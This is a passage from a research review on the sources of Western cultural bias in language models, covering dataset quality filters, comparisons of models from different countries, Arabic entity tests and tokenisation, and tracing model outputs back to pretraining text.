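Developers of image datasets often filter with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how closely an image and its caption match. The developers of DataComp, a research collection of images and captions from Common Crawl, kept the best-matching 30% of pairs. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs and ran a language detector on a sample of 100,000 captions.

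English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed the CLIP filter. The overall pass rate was 30%, so only about 20% of the other captions can have passed, and the filter raised the English share to about 57%. CLIP had learned from English captions, so it is poor at recognising when a Thai or Arabic caption is a good match for its image.

After English, Western languages such as Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates, though most speakers of Spanish and Portuguese live in Latin America. Hong and colleagues also found lower pass rates for sites with non-Western country-code domains. When they looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and did not always appear. Much of the geographical skew in this filter therefore seems to come from language.

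Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a filter removes more data from groups that are already rare in the pool. This fits their results for language, but rarity predicted exclusion less consistently for faces. When they grouped images of single faces by how CLIP represents race, the White group made up two-thirds of the images, but images in the much smaller Black and Latino groups passed the filter more often.

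### Filters in current use

The quality classifiers in AboutMe date from the time of GPT-3 and the first Llama. Many developers now select pages for educational value, and the best-known result is FineWeb-Edu. Its developers had Meta's Llama 3 rate web pages for educational value, trained a small model on the ratings and applied it to the English corpus FineWeb. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the usual threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, and a looser threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Part of the English training text for the open multilingual model *Apertus* (2025) comes from FineWeb-Edu and two similar selections. The older problem with language detectors also remains, because FineWeb admits only pages that its detector scores at 0.65 or higher for English.

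Because the selection is so strict, even small regional differences in scores could have a large effect on the mix. However, no audit of FineWeb-Edu by region, like the one in AboutMe, seems to have been published. The closest evidence concerns African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to detect it in pretraining corpora, and found it in about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. The paper also tested 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to the English associated with White Americans. Two of the three exceptions included Wikipedia in their reference text, although Wikipedia's formal style would suggest the opposite result.

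These figures depend on a weak classifier. Three native speakers checked some of the C4 texts it had identified as African American Language and found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23% to 31% of those it had given the highest probabilities. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The filter test used texts from the same high range of probabilities, so some of the low scores may reflect spam. Like the school newspaper study, this one concerns groups within the United States.

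Most pipelines also remove text that looks obscene or hateful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list of sexual words used to filter C4 flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus flagged 8.1%. The filters clearly disagree, but these rates don't show how much text about Central America a developer would lose. The 99.3% rate may also come from a batch of near-identical pages.

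Developers increasingly build separate filters for other languages, partly because rules written for English can fail on them. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic-centred system, gives the example of a high-quality Arabic article that failed a C4 rule. Fanar's educational classifier still used the same rating instructions as FineWeb-Edu. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes another Arabic model, tried both the original instructions and an Arabic translation. Its educational classifier kept 137 billion words, compared with 171 billion for an alternative classifier, and the model trained on the educational classifier's selection had the highest accuracy. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) departs further from the English approach by predicting several properties of each Romanian text, on the grounds that educational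 value alone is not enough.

A filter that runs only on Arabic pages can change the mix of topics in the Arabic training data, though it does not set the amount of Arabic relative to English. Under these instructions, a post about a family's Ramadan meals may score lower for educational value than a physics lesson, which is much the same in Cairo and Chicago. A classifier that used the Western-leaning Arabic Wikipedia as its standard could also favour pages about Western subjects. Both effects are plausible, but confirming either would require a count of Arab and Western content before and after filtering, which benchmark accuracy and word counts do not provide.

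In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign countries or territories to documents in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2, which together hold 30.9 billion documents. Because FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, researchers could use these labels to compare the geography of the documents before and after the educational filter. The labels cover only 26% of documents, and they are noisy. Even among the highest-confidence labels, only 41% matched the page's declared region, where there was one. The labels also exclude pages discarded before reaching the two corpora, so an audit of the earlier language and quality filters would need labels for those pages too.

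## Comparisons of finished models trained in different languages and countries

The easiest way to look for causes in the models themselves is to ask finished models from different places the same questions. If English text causes the skew, a model trained on more Arabic should answer more like Egyptian respondents than a comparable English model does, and a model trained on more Chinese should answer more like Chinese respondents. Because this is a comparison between models, the Arabic model could still answer more like Americans than like Egyptians and fit the prediction, as long as it answered more like Egyptians than the English model did.

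### Egyptian and American survey answers

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested the Arabic half of this prediction on four models. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat were trained mostly on English, and mT0-XXL on a more balanced mix of languages. AceGPT-Chat is LLaMA-2-Chat with further training on Arabic and English text. The researchers selected 303 Egyptian and 303 American respondents from the World Values Survey, matched by sex, age, class, education and marital status. They told each model to answer 30 of the survey's questions as each of these people, once in English and once in Arabic.

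The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The exact score is the percentage of answers that match the real person's. The soft score gives partial credit for near misses. On a question with n ordered options, an answer k steps away earns 1 − k/(n − 1), so an answer one step off on a four-point scale earns 0.67. They left out questions on which the matched Egyptian and American had agreed. The table gives averages over both prompt languages.

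| Model | Egypt, soft | US, soft | Soft gap | Egypt, exact | US, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6 | 64.9 | 16.3 | 26.0 | 39.3 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 46.3 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.9 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 47.8 | 52.8 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 |
| Average | 47.2 | 59.1 | 11.9 | 27.0 | 33.8 |

The gaps fall in the predicted order, widest for the two English models and narrowest for the Arabic one. But AceGPT's gap is narrow mainly because it is worse at answering as an American. Its soft score is 10.3 points lower than LLaMA-2-Chat's for the United States and only 1.5 points higher for Egypt. The researchers suggest that it lost some of its knowledge of the United States. Its answers may also just be less consistent. When the researchers reworded a question in English, AceGPT's consistency score was 62 out of 100, compared with 79 for LLaMA-2-Chat.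 Inconsistent answers would lower the American score without bringing the model's answers any closer to those of Egyptians.

The exact scores fit the prediction better than the soft scores do. On the exact score, AceGPT gained 5.2 points for Egypt and matched Egyptians slightly more often than Americans. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that all four models are significantly closer to the Americans, but for AceGPT this is true only of the soft score.

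The language of the prompt had a smaller effect. With Arabic prompts, GPT-3.5's soft score rose by 3.1 points for Egypt and fell by 2.2 for the United States, and AceGPT's scores moved in the same directions by a little over 3 points each. LLaMA-2-Chat did worse on both countries in Arabic, probably because it was trained on so little Arabic. mT0-XXL did better on both, gaining 4.6 points when answering as an American, which is hard to explain by the amount of Arabic or English in its training.

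### Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, chose Danish and Dutch, which each have one main home country, to test whether models get their values from pretraining text in the language of the prompt or from later training, which is mostly in English. They reasoned that answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion in the first case, even though Danish is a small part of the training data, and American opinion in the second. They included Portuguese and English, which are official languages in several countries, to test which country a model leans towards when the language doesn't indicate one.

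The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 then labelled each imaginary reply as for or against, and the researchers calculated the share in favour for each topic. They measured a model's alignment with a country as the rank correlation between these shares and the country's actual shares in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They tested three of Google's Gemma models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

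Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion in Dutch, and three were in Danish. All six leaned towards the United States in English, and none did in Portuguese. Neither of the two causes explains why Dutch and Danish differ. Dutch has more speakers and more text on the web, so a shortage of local text should have affected Danish more.

The test also separates the causes less cleanly than the researchers intended, because English pretraining text could bring American values into Danish answers even if fine-tuning contributed nothing. The differences they were looking for are small. Most pairs of countries in the study correlated with each other at 0.7 to 0.95, while the best model reached only about 0.4 with any country.

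Rystrøm and colleagues then asked whether models that are better at a language also fit its speakers' values better. Their regression has the form

A = α + β₁C + β₂M,

where A is alignment and M is the model's average score on language benchmarks. C is self-consistency, the correlation between a model's answers when it gets the same topic repeatedly. The constant α varies by model, and the slope β₂ varies by model family and language. For Gemma, β₂ was positive and significant in all four languages. For OpenAI's models it was positive in English (0.11), not significantly different from zero in Portuguese and Danish, and negative in Dutch (−0.19). In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues added the OLMo models from the research institute AI2 and found no consistent relationship there either.

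The Gemma and OpenAI slopes are each based on only three models, so they are weak evidence for any precise claim. They are still evidence against the idea that American-leaning answers in other languages result only from poor language skills. Self-consistency had a much larger coefficient, 0.62, but part of that is automatic, because random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with anything.

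### Models built in China and Poland

The developer's country is another rough stand-in for the training data, since a Chinese company will probably use more Chinese text and more Chinese annotators than an American one. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five American and five Chinese models. The researchers told each model to answer social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages.

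The models tended to give similar, middling answers for every country, so a country with middling values would look well represented by accident. To correct for this, the researchers divided the distance from a country's real scores to the average country's scores by the distance from the country's real scores to the model's answers. A program that always gave the average country's answers would get a ratio of 1. The models' mean ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, 0.87 for China and 0.59 for Bangladesh. It was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, which means the models did worse on those countries than that program would have.

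The Chinese models also portrayed Americans better than they portrayed Chinese people, and better than the American models portrayed Americans, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese.

Role-play does not show the values that a model expresses by default. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) measured both default and role-played values with a later version of Hofstede's survey. The eight models tested included GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the prompt named no country, most of the models expressed values closest to those of the United States. Naming a country moved seven of the models towards that country's values, though the models had trouble with China and Japan.

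In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues describe the same kind of gap as Arif and colleagues. Models prompted in languages other than English give English-centric answers by default, but much more local ones once the prompt states the cultural setting. A Chinese model may therefore have learned a good deal from Chinese text that its default answers don't reflect.

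The most recent comparison, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), tested Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. The researchers gave the models 63 personas from three countries and compared their answers with those of matching World Values Survey respondents. They used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far responses would have to move on average along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the scale's length. No model did best on its home country. Qwen's distance from Chinese respondents was 0.436, the largest for any pairing of model and country. But Qwen is about a third of the size of the other two models, so its poor result may have little to do with where it was built.

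### Noise and the survey instrument

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are stable enough to compare. Nguyen and Ahmad tested that assumption for the cultural map, using the ten survey items and twelve models introduced earlier. They varied the random seed, which changes the model's sampling of words, and then varied the instructions, with ten wordings in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). For each model m and question q, they calculated

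NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q).

The numerator adds the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across instructions. The denominator is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. If a model's answers vary by 0.8 points across seeds and 1.2 across instructions, while the models' averages vary by 1.6, the noise-to-signal ratio is 1.25. When the ratio is above 1, a single round of questions can't reliably distinguish that model from the group average.

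The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable model-question pairs (42%), and above 2 for 14. Commercial models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and GPT-4o-mini's on two. The question on abortion had the highest median ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Averaging over several wordings reduces random variation but not this kind of shift, because the friendly and combative tones both tended to push the models towards self-expression and secular values.

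These results undermine claims about differences between models, such as the claim that Qwen is more Western than GPT-4o. They are much weaker evidence against the finding that all the models lean the same way, because the ratio's denominator measures only how far the models differ from one another. If twelve models all gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be close to zero and even slight noise would produce a high ratio.

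Nguyen and Ahmad go further and argue that the skew may come from the survey as much as from the training data. The models that shared the lean towards self-expression came from several countries, but all of them answered the same ten questions in English. The survey could plausibly exaggerate the skew because it compares a model's answers with national averages. Four of the models always gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10 for justifiability. A country's average can reach 10 only if everyone gives that answer, so a model that is merely inclined towards tolerance can score higher than the most tolerant country.

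The rest of their argument depends on models that should have been exceptions to the pattern. They describe AceGPT as an explicit test of whether Arabic training moves a model towards Arab values, and write that it does not move that way. But their table gives AceGPT no position on the map, because it refused to answer the question on national pride. When they substituted the midpoint of the scale for that answer, purely as an illustration, AceGPT was placed at about (0.5, 1.5), with its nearest neighbours in East Asia and Eastern Europe. That is further from the self-expression end than any of the ten models they could place, which if anything is a move away from the West on that axis. The twelve models also don't include the Llama 2 model that AceGPT was built from, so there is no starting point for measuring a move.

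Their other example is the Qwen2.5 family, whose three models all fell in the self-expression half. But the smaller two had secular scores of 3.8 and 4.0, far above every other model's, while the largest scored −0.6. With scores this scattered, the family provides little evidence about the effect of Chinese text.

The survey can't fully explain the lean towards the United States, which also appears with other methods, including role-play in Arabic and Rystrøm and colleagues' imaginary respondents in Dutch. Overlapping training data may also lead models from different countries to agree, which would produce the same pattern as a flaw in the survey.

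### The preference for Japan

Models give less Western answers to open questions about places. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" and told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly. They repeated this in 24 languages and used another model to extract the countries from the answers.

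Most answers were about a country where the language of the prompt is official, with the share ranging from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. Among other countries, Japan was mentioned most often (13,261 times), followed by the United States (9,518). The United States appeared more often than Japan in answers from two of the eight models, Command R and GPT-4o-mini, and equally often in answers from Gemini. Answers from the Chinese model Qwen mentioned Japan 1,861 times and China 434 times outside Chinese prompts.

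The totals overstate Japan's lead because they exclude mentions of the United States in answers to English prompts. Without the English and Japanese prompts, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 mentions against 8,782, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. Even so, Japan was well ahead in answers to English prompts, with 2,893 mentions to the United States' 2,028.

To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight base models and their fine-tuned versions the questions in English. The table gives average mentions per model over the 1,320 questions.

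| Country | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France | 53 | 23 |
| Germany | 43 | 20 |
| No country identified | 243 | 13 |

Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models. Mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four, although the researchers describe a sharp increase in every family. Mentions of China rose in all three Qwen models, in one case from 32 to 310, and fell in the other five. The Qwen figures are evidence against the researchers' claim that fine-tuning overrides a model's origin. They are also the clearest sign in any of these comparisons that a developer's country affects a model's answers, and the effect appears after pretraining.

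For AI2's OLMo models, the researchers could also test the version after supervised fine-tuning but before preference tuning, and most of the change had already happened by then. In OLMo 3 7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 during supervised fine-tuning, while mentions of the United States barely changed. In the older OLMo 2 7B, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520, and those of Japan only from 64 to 130. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't push every model towards the same country, so the choice of examples may matter.

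The base models needed a different prompt, with worked examples that named two countries, and the researchers discarded answers that repeated either one. OLMo 3's base model gave no usable country for 608 of the questions. When the researchers tried the same prompt on three fine-tuned models, Japan and the United States still came up often, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole change. But Japan was already among the three most mentioned countries in the base models, so fine-tuning may have amplified a preference that came from pretraining.

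A model's preference for Japanese examples is also weak evidence about its values. Luther and Brown's models had trouble matching Japanese survey answers even when told to. On the evidence so far, models can pick Kyoto as the setting for a question about festivals and still give American answers about family or authority.

### Confounders

The main problem with these comparisons is that the supposedly non-Western models are often partly Western. AceGPT began as LLaMA-2-Chat, which an American company had pretrained mostly on English and fine-tuned, and its developers then trained it further on Arabic. If it still resembles Americans, that may show only that the Arabic training did not erase the effects of the English training. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted to include a model trained only on Arabic, but the available ones couldn't follow their instructions. Naous and colleagues did include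 such models in their entity tests, and those models also tended towards Western answers.

Fine-tuning on answers written by another company's model could have a similar effect. Developers often do this because it is much cheaper than paying people to write the answers. A Chinese model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers could pick up American defaults even if most of its pretraining text were Chinese.

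Outsiders usually can't check either possibility without the training data. AlKhamissi and colleagues could describe GPT-3.5's pretraining only as "majority English". Nguyen and Ahmad say the Qwen models were trained heavily on Chinese text but don't say what proportion of the data was Chinese. Without that number, researchers can't relate Qwen's answers to the amount of Chinese in its training.

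Researchers have still drawn causal conclusions from such tests. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that GPT models often answered non-English questions with holidays, songs and opinions from English-speaking cultures. They attributed this to the predominance of English in the training data. They may well be right, but English fine-tuning examples or American annotators would produce the same results.

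Sukiennik and colleagues found a close correlation across 20 countries between how well models portray a country and how much web content exists in its main language. They conclude that developers should make more training data from other countries available. But the United States is far ahead of the other 19 countries on both measures, and one such outlier can produce a strong correlation by itself. Its web content figure also includes all English pages, wherever they were written. The models' scores also correlated strongly with GDP, so the same reasoning would support the conclusion that models portray a country better because it is rich.

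## Tracing model behaviour back to passages in the training text

Models from different countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of their training text. Tracing avoids part of this problem. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as naming a dish, and search the training text for passages that could have produced it. They then test whether the number of such passages predicts the behaviour across many dishes or countries. For example, a model may put pizza in an Arabic sentence where makloube, an upside-down rice dish, would fit better. If frequency is the cause, pizza should appear more often than makloube in the model's Arabic training text, and in other pairs of dishes, the one the model favours should also appear more often.

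### Western content in Arabic text

CAMeL, an Arabic entity test by Naous and colleagues, has 628 posts and 20,368 entities of eight kinds, including foods, cities and sports clubs. It counts European and North American entities as Western. In one post, the writer boasts that their Arab cooking can fix whatever the world spoils, then names the dish they made that day. The researchers removed the dish's name, leaving a gap. Suppose a model gives the Arab dishes kabsa and makloube probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0005 in that gap, and the Western dishes pizza and lasagne 0.002 and 0.0003. The Western dish is more probable in only one of the four Arab-Western pairs, pizza against makloube, so the score is 25%.

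The 11 models trained only on Arabic averaged between 46% and 57% on posts with an Arab setting. Their scores were only 0.6 to 3.2 points higher (worse) on posts with no cultural setting, so the models made almost no use of the setting. English training text can't directly explain this, so Naous and colleagues suspected that Western content in the Arabic text was the cause.

The researchers used simple word-counting models for this reason. Arabic Wikipedia had the highest Western score, followed by international news and web pages, while local news and tweets had the lowest. The international news collection includes Arabic articles from the BBC, CNN and Deutsche Welle, and nearly half of its 3.5 million articles come from outlets that are international or based outside the Arab world. For web pages, the researchers point to machine translation, citing an analysis by Brian Thompson and colleagues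 that found a large fraction of web text to be machine-translated. An Arabic page translated from English would probably keep the American restaurants and surnames mentioned in the original.

The researchers looked for signs of translation in the grammar. Arabic verbs indicate their subject, so writers often drop the word for "I", while a translation from English may keep it. When the researchers deleted this pronoun from the prompts, nearly all the multilingual models became less inclined towards Western entities, but only half of the Arabic-only models did. The effects on the Arabic-only models were also small. ARBERT's score fell by 0.7 points and MARBERT's rose by 1.3.

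The ranking of the six collections only weakly predicts the scores of full language models. MARBERT was trained only on tweets, one of the least Western sources, and mBERT only on Wikipedia in many languages, but both scored 49% on the posts with an Arab setting. Two versions of CAMeLBERT, one trained on Arabic dialects and the other on formal standard Arabic, both scored 57%. The word-counting models' scores mainly reflect how common the entities are in each collection. They show that Arabic text contains Western content, but the amount does not seem to determine how strongly a larger model prefers Western entities.

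### Arab words with several meanings

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) extends the test to English with CAMeL-2, which has 58,086 entities and 367 posts in both languages. For 117 longer posts, the model must read the post and copy out the entity it mentions, such as a town's name, which tests recognition rather than preference. The table gives the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in percent.

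| Entity type | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Female names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Male names | 75.5 | 76.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Places of worship | 82.5 | 83.0 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
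| Beverages | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The Western lead averages 4.3 points in Arabic and 0.6 in English. Naous and Xu describe the lead in Arabic as consistent, but it is large for only three of the eight types, and Llama recognised Arab authors and beverages better than Western ones. The lead in English may be small because most scores are above 95%, which leaves little room for a gap. The fill-in-the-gap test doesn't have this problem, and the models usually leaned less towards Western entities in English on that test too. Their scores for names and locations fell as low as 15% to 30%. Food and beverages were an exception, with high Western scores in both languages.

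To find out why Arabic was harder, the researchers counted how often each Arab entity appears in mC4, a public web corpus. Accuracy rose with the count at first, and the models did best on entities with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. But accuracy dropped for entities with more than a million, which suggests that lack of exposure was not the whole problem. The drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

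Many of these very frequent entities are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" also means "flipped", and the name of one town also means "proposed". A search for the word counts every use, so a high count may include very few mentions of the dish or the town. English has fewer such cases, partly because capital letters mark names. Naous and Xu measured this by recording whether each of the 100 most frequent names in the corpus appeared as a noun, verb, adjective or something else, then calculating the entropy

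H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of uses with grammatical role i. A word that is always a noun scores 0 bits, and one that is a noun half the time and an adjective the other half scores 1 bit. The Arabic names averaged 0.80 bits and the English ones 0.10, or 0.27 without capitals.

The best evidence that double meanings matter comes from a comparison among Arab places. Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent locations in each Arab country and used a dictionary to identify names with other meanings. The largest models had about 70% accuracy on these names, while most models came close to 90% on the rest. A general preference for the West can't explain the difference, because all the places were Arab. Llama's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for some countries where many place names are ordinary words. It did best on places in Comoros, whose names mostly come from Comorian. Its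 accuracy was near 90% for every Western country, since a transliteration such as "Manchester" rarely means anything else in Arabic.

Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish also use Arabic script, so a word can be a place name in one language and an ordinary word in another. Naous and Xu give the example of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, whose name they say is also the Persian word for "weight". Accuracy tended to fall as the name of an Arab location or food became more common in text in these languages. Personal names were less affected, perhaps because many are also personal names in Persian or Urdu. This analysis is harder to interpret than the one on place names, because Persian and Urdu have borrowed many Arabic words, so a word that is common in those languages is often common in Arabic too.

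### Tokenisation

A language model processes text as tokens, which developers define before pretraining in a separate step called tokenisation. One widely used method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. If "t" and "h" are often adjacent, "th" becomes a token, and a later merge may produce "the". Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into pieces.

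Each token has one entry in the model's vocabulary, whatever it means in a given sentence. A common Arabic adjective will probably become a single token, and if the same word also names a dish or town, the model must use the surrounding words to tell which is meant. A transliterated Western name is more likely to be split into several tokens, and that sequence will usually have only one meaning.

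Naous and Xu found the lowest accuracy for Arab locations that were single tokens, especially those with another meaning. Accuracy improved when the tokeniser split the name into more pieces. The problem was most visible in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and has about 93,000 Arabic tokens. Across models, accuracy on single-token entities was highest with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies and dropped sharply with very large ones. This fits the explanation that tokenisation affects accuracy, because a larger vocabulary has room for more whole words. But the models also differ in size, design and training text, and Naous and Xu did not retrain any of them with a different tokeniser.

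A large vocabulary also doesn't seem to make models prefer Western entities. In the original CAMeL results, ARBERT, which has a large vocabulary, had one of the lowest Western scores, at 46%. The first AceGPT inherited a vocabulary with only 54 Arabic tokens, little more than the alphabet, and scored 60%. Tokenisation may therefore be a better explanation for why models fail to recognise some Arab entities than for why they choose Western ones.

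In these results, part of the measured skew comes from the writing system and the tokeniser. A Western name could cause the same problem if its Arabic spelling were also a common word, just as "Ben" can be spelled like the Arabic words for "son of" and ground coffee. Adding more Arabic text might not close the gap, because it would add more uses of the word makloube to mean "flipped" as well as more mentions of the dish.

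Comparing Llama 3.3 with AceGPT-v2, a version of Llama 3 with further Arabic training, gives only a rough test of that training, because the two models started from different versions of Llama. On the recognition test in Arabic, AceGPT-v2 scored 9.1 points higher on Arab foods than on Western ones, whereas Llama 3.3 scored 0.6 points lower on Arab foods. On locations, AceGPT-v2 still scored 11.4 points higher on Western names than on Arab ones. This gap was smaller than Llama 3.3's 14.9 points only because AceGPT-v2 did worse on Western locations. Its accuracy on Arab locations was also slightly lower (78.6% against 80.7%). Larger models recognised ambiguous place names more often than smaller ones.

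### Memorised and generic associations

Naous and Xu used mC4 as a substitute because the developers of the models they tested had not released the training text. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, searched the actual training text of OLMo-7B, an open model from AI2. They prompted the base model with sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing for each of 110 nationalities. They then used another model to extract the foods and garments from the completions.

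The next step was to decide whether the training text linked each item to the nationality in the prompt. For a document that mentions both, Li and colleagues calculated

SNR = log₂[n(target culture) / (n(all other cultures) + ε)],

where n is the number of mentions and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A document counts as evidence if the target culture gets at least as many mentions as all the others combined (an SNR of 0 or more) and the item and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most that the model reads at once. If the SNR is between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences. A page about miso soup that mentions Japan six times and other countries four times has an SNR of log₂(1.5) = 0.58, so it counts. With three mentions of Japan and five of other countries, the SNR is −0.74, and the page counts only if Japan and the soup are close together.

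The researchers then calculated what share of the documents mentioning the item count as evidence for each culture. They call the item's association with a culture memorised if that culture's share is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures the model produced the item for. They call an item diffuse, or generic, if the model produced it for at least half of the 110 cultures. Most of the remaining items are broader descriptions, such as "robe" for a kimono, or variants of generic items, such as "black T-shirt".

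| Type of item | Distinct foods | Food answers | Distinct garments | Clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the culture in the prompt | 46% | 4.1% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Memorised for another culture | included above | 11% | included above | 4% |
| Generic | 4% | 79.2% | 11% | 91.1% |
| Broader description of a memorised item | about 30% | 4.9% | 32% | 3.1% |

OLMo produced many culturally specific items, but most of them only rarely. Fewer than 100 generic foods, such as chicken, rice and meat, made up about four-fifths of its food answers. Almost all the generic clothing items, which included jeans, shirts and sweaters, appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training text as the memorised garments. Li and colleagues did not label items as Western, and people wear jeans in most countries. Still, a model that gives nearly every nationality jeans and a T-shirt could easily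 look Western on a test of entities.

Cultures mentioned in more training documents on a topic also had more memorised items. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their items were also assigned to other cultures more often, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. All but 13 cultures had at least one memorised food, while only 45 had a memorised garment.

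The model seems to have learned a lot about some non-Western cuisines and very little about others. The five cultures with the most memorised foods were Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria. Memorised items made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

Part of the correlation with frequency comes from the definition of "memorised". A culture with more documents has more chances to appear alongside a dish, which raises its share of the evidence. The cutoff also tends to assign a shared dish to the country with the most text. Biryani counted as memorised for India but not for Pakistan, so when the model named it for a Pakistani neighbour, the researchers treated the answer as borrowed from another culture, although it is a good answer. If the model gives an item to only six or seven cultures, none of them can pass the cutoff, because no value in a group of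 seven can be more than √6 (about 2.45) standard deviations above the mean.

Li and colleagues checked their labels with 257 people born in one of eight countries and living in the United States. Agreement on which items were emblematic of a culture was fairly good, with an F1 score (which balances missed items against false alarms) of 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food. Some disagreements arose because the method picked up everyday habits that people don't think of as emblematic, such as wearing business suits in Japan.

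### One association through the training stages

Users normally talk to a fine-tuned model, which may have lost some of the base model's associations. No study seems to have traced a Western association from the training text through each stage of an open model, but Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this for gender and occupation in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They used the same model, OLMo-7B, and its training corpus, Dolma.

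The study retrieved up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. Three versions of the model then wrote about people in these jobs: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after preference tuning. The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the gendered texts was above or below their share in Dolma.

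| Occupations | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |

The base model's output correlated strongly with Dolma and exaggerated its gender imbalance. After fine-tuning, the correlation was moderate to low and women appeared more often than in Dolma, though their representation increased much less in construction than in computing. Counts from the pretraining text therefore predicted the base model's behaviour fairly well but the fine-tuned model's poorly.

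Counts from the fine-tuning data would not have predicted the final result either. Men made up 61% of the gendered references in the supervised examples, and they also outnumbered women in the answers that raters preferred. Thaler and colleagues suggest that preference tuning raised women's share because the rejected answers skewed even further towards men (an imbalance of 20.4%, compared with 12.8% for the preferred answers). This is plausible because preference tuning trains a model on the difference between the two sets. By the same logic, preference data full of Western content could make a model less Western if the rejected answers were even more Western.

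Some of the change may come from differences in the prompts. The base model completed sentences such as "The plumber enjoys", while the tuned models answered requests to describe a specific plumber.

### Correlation and cause

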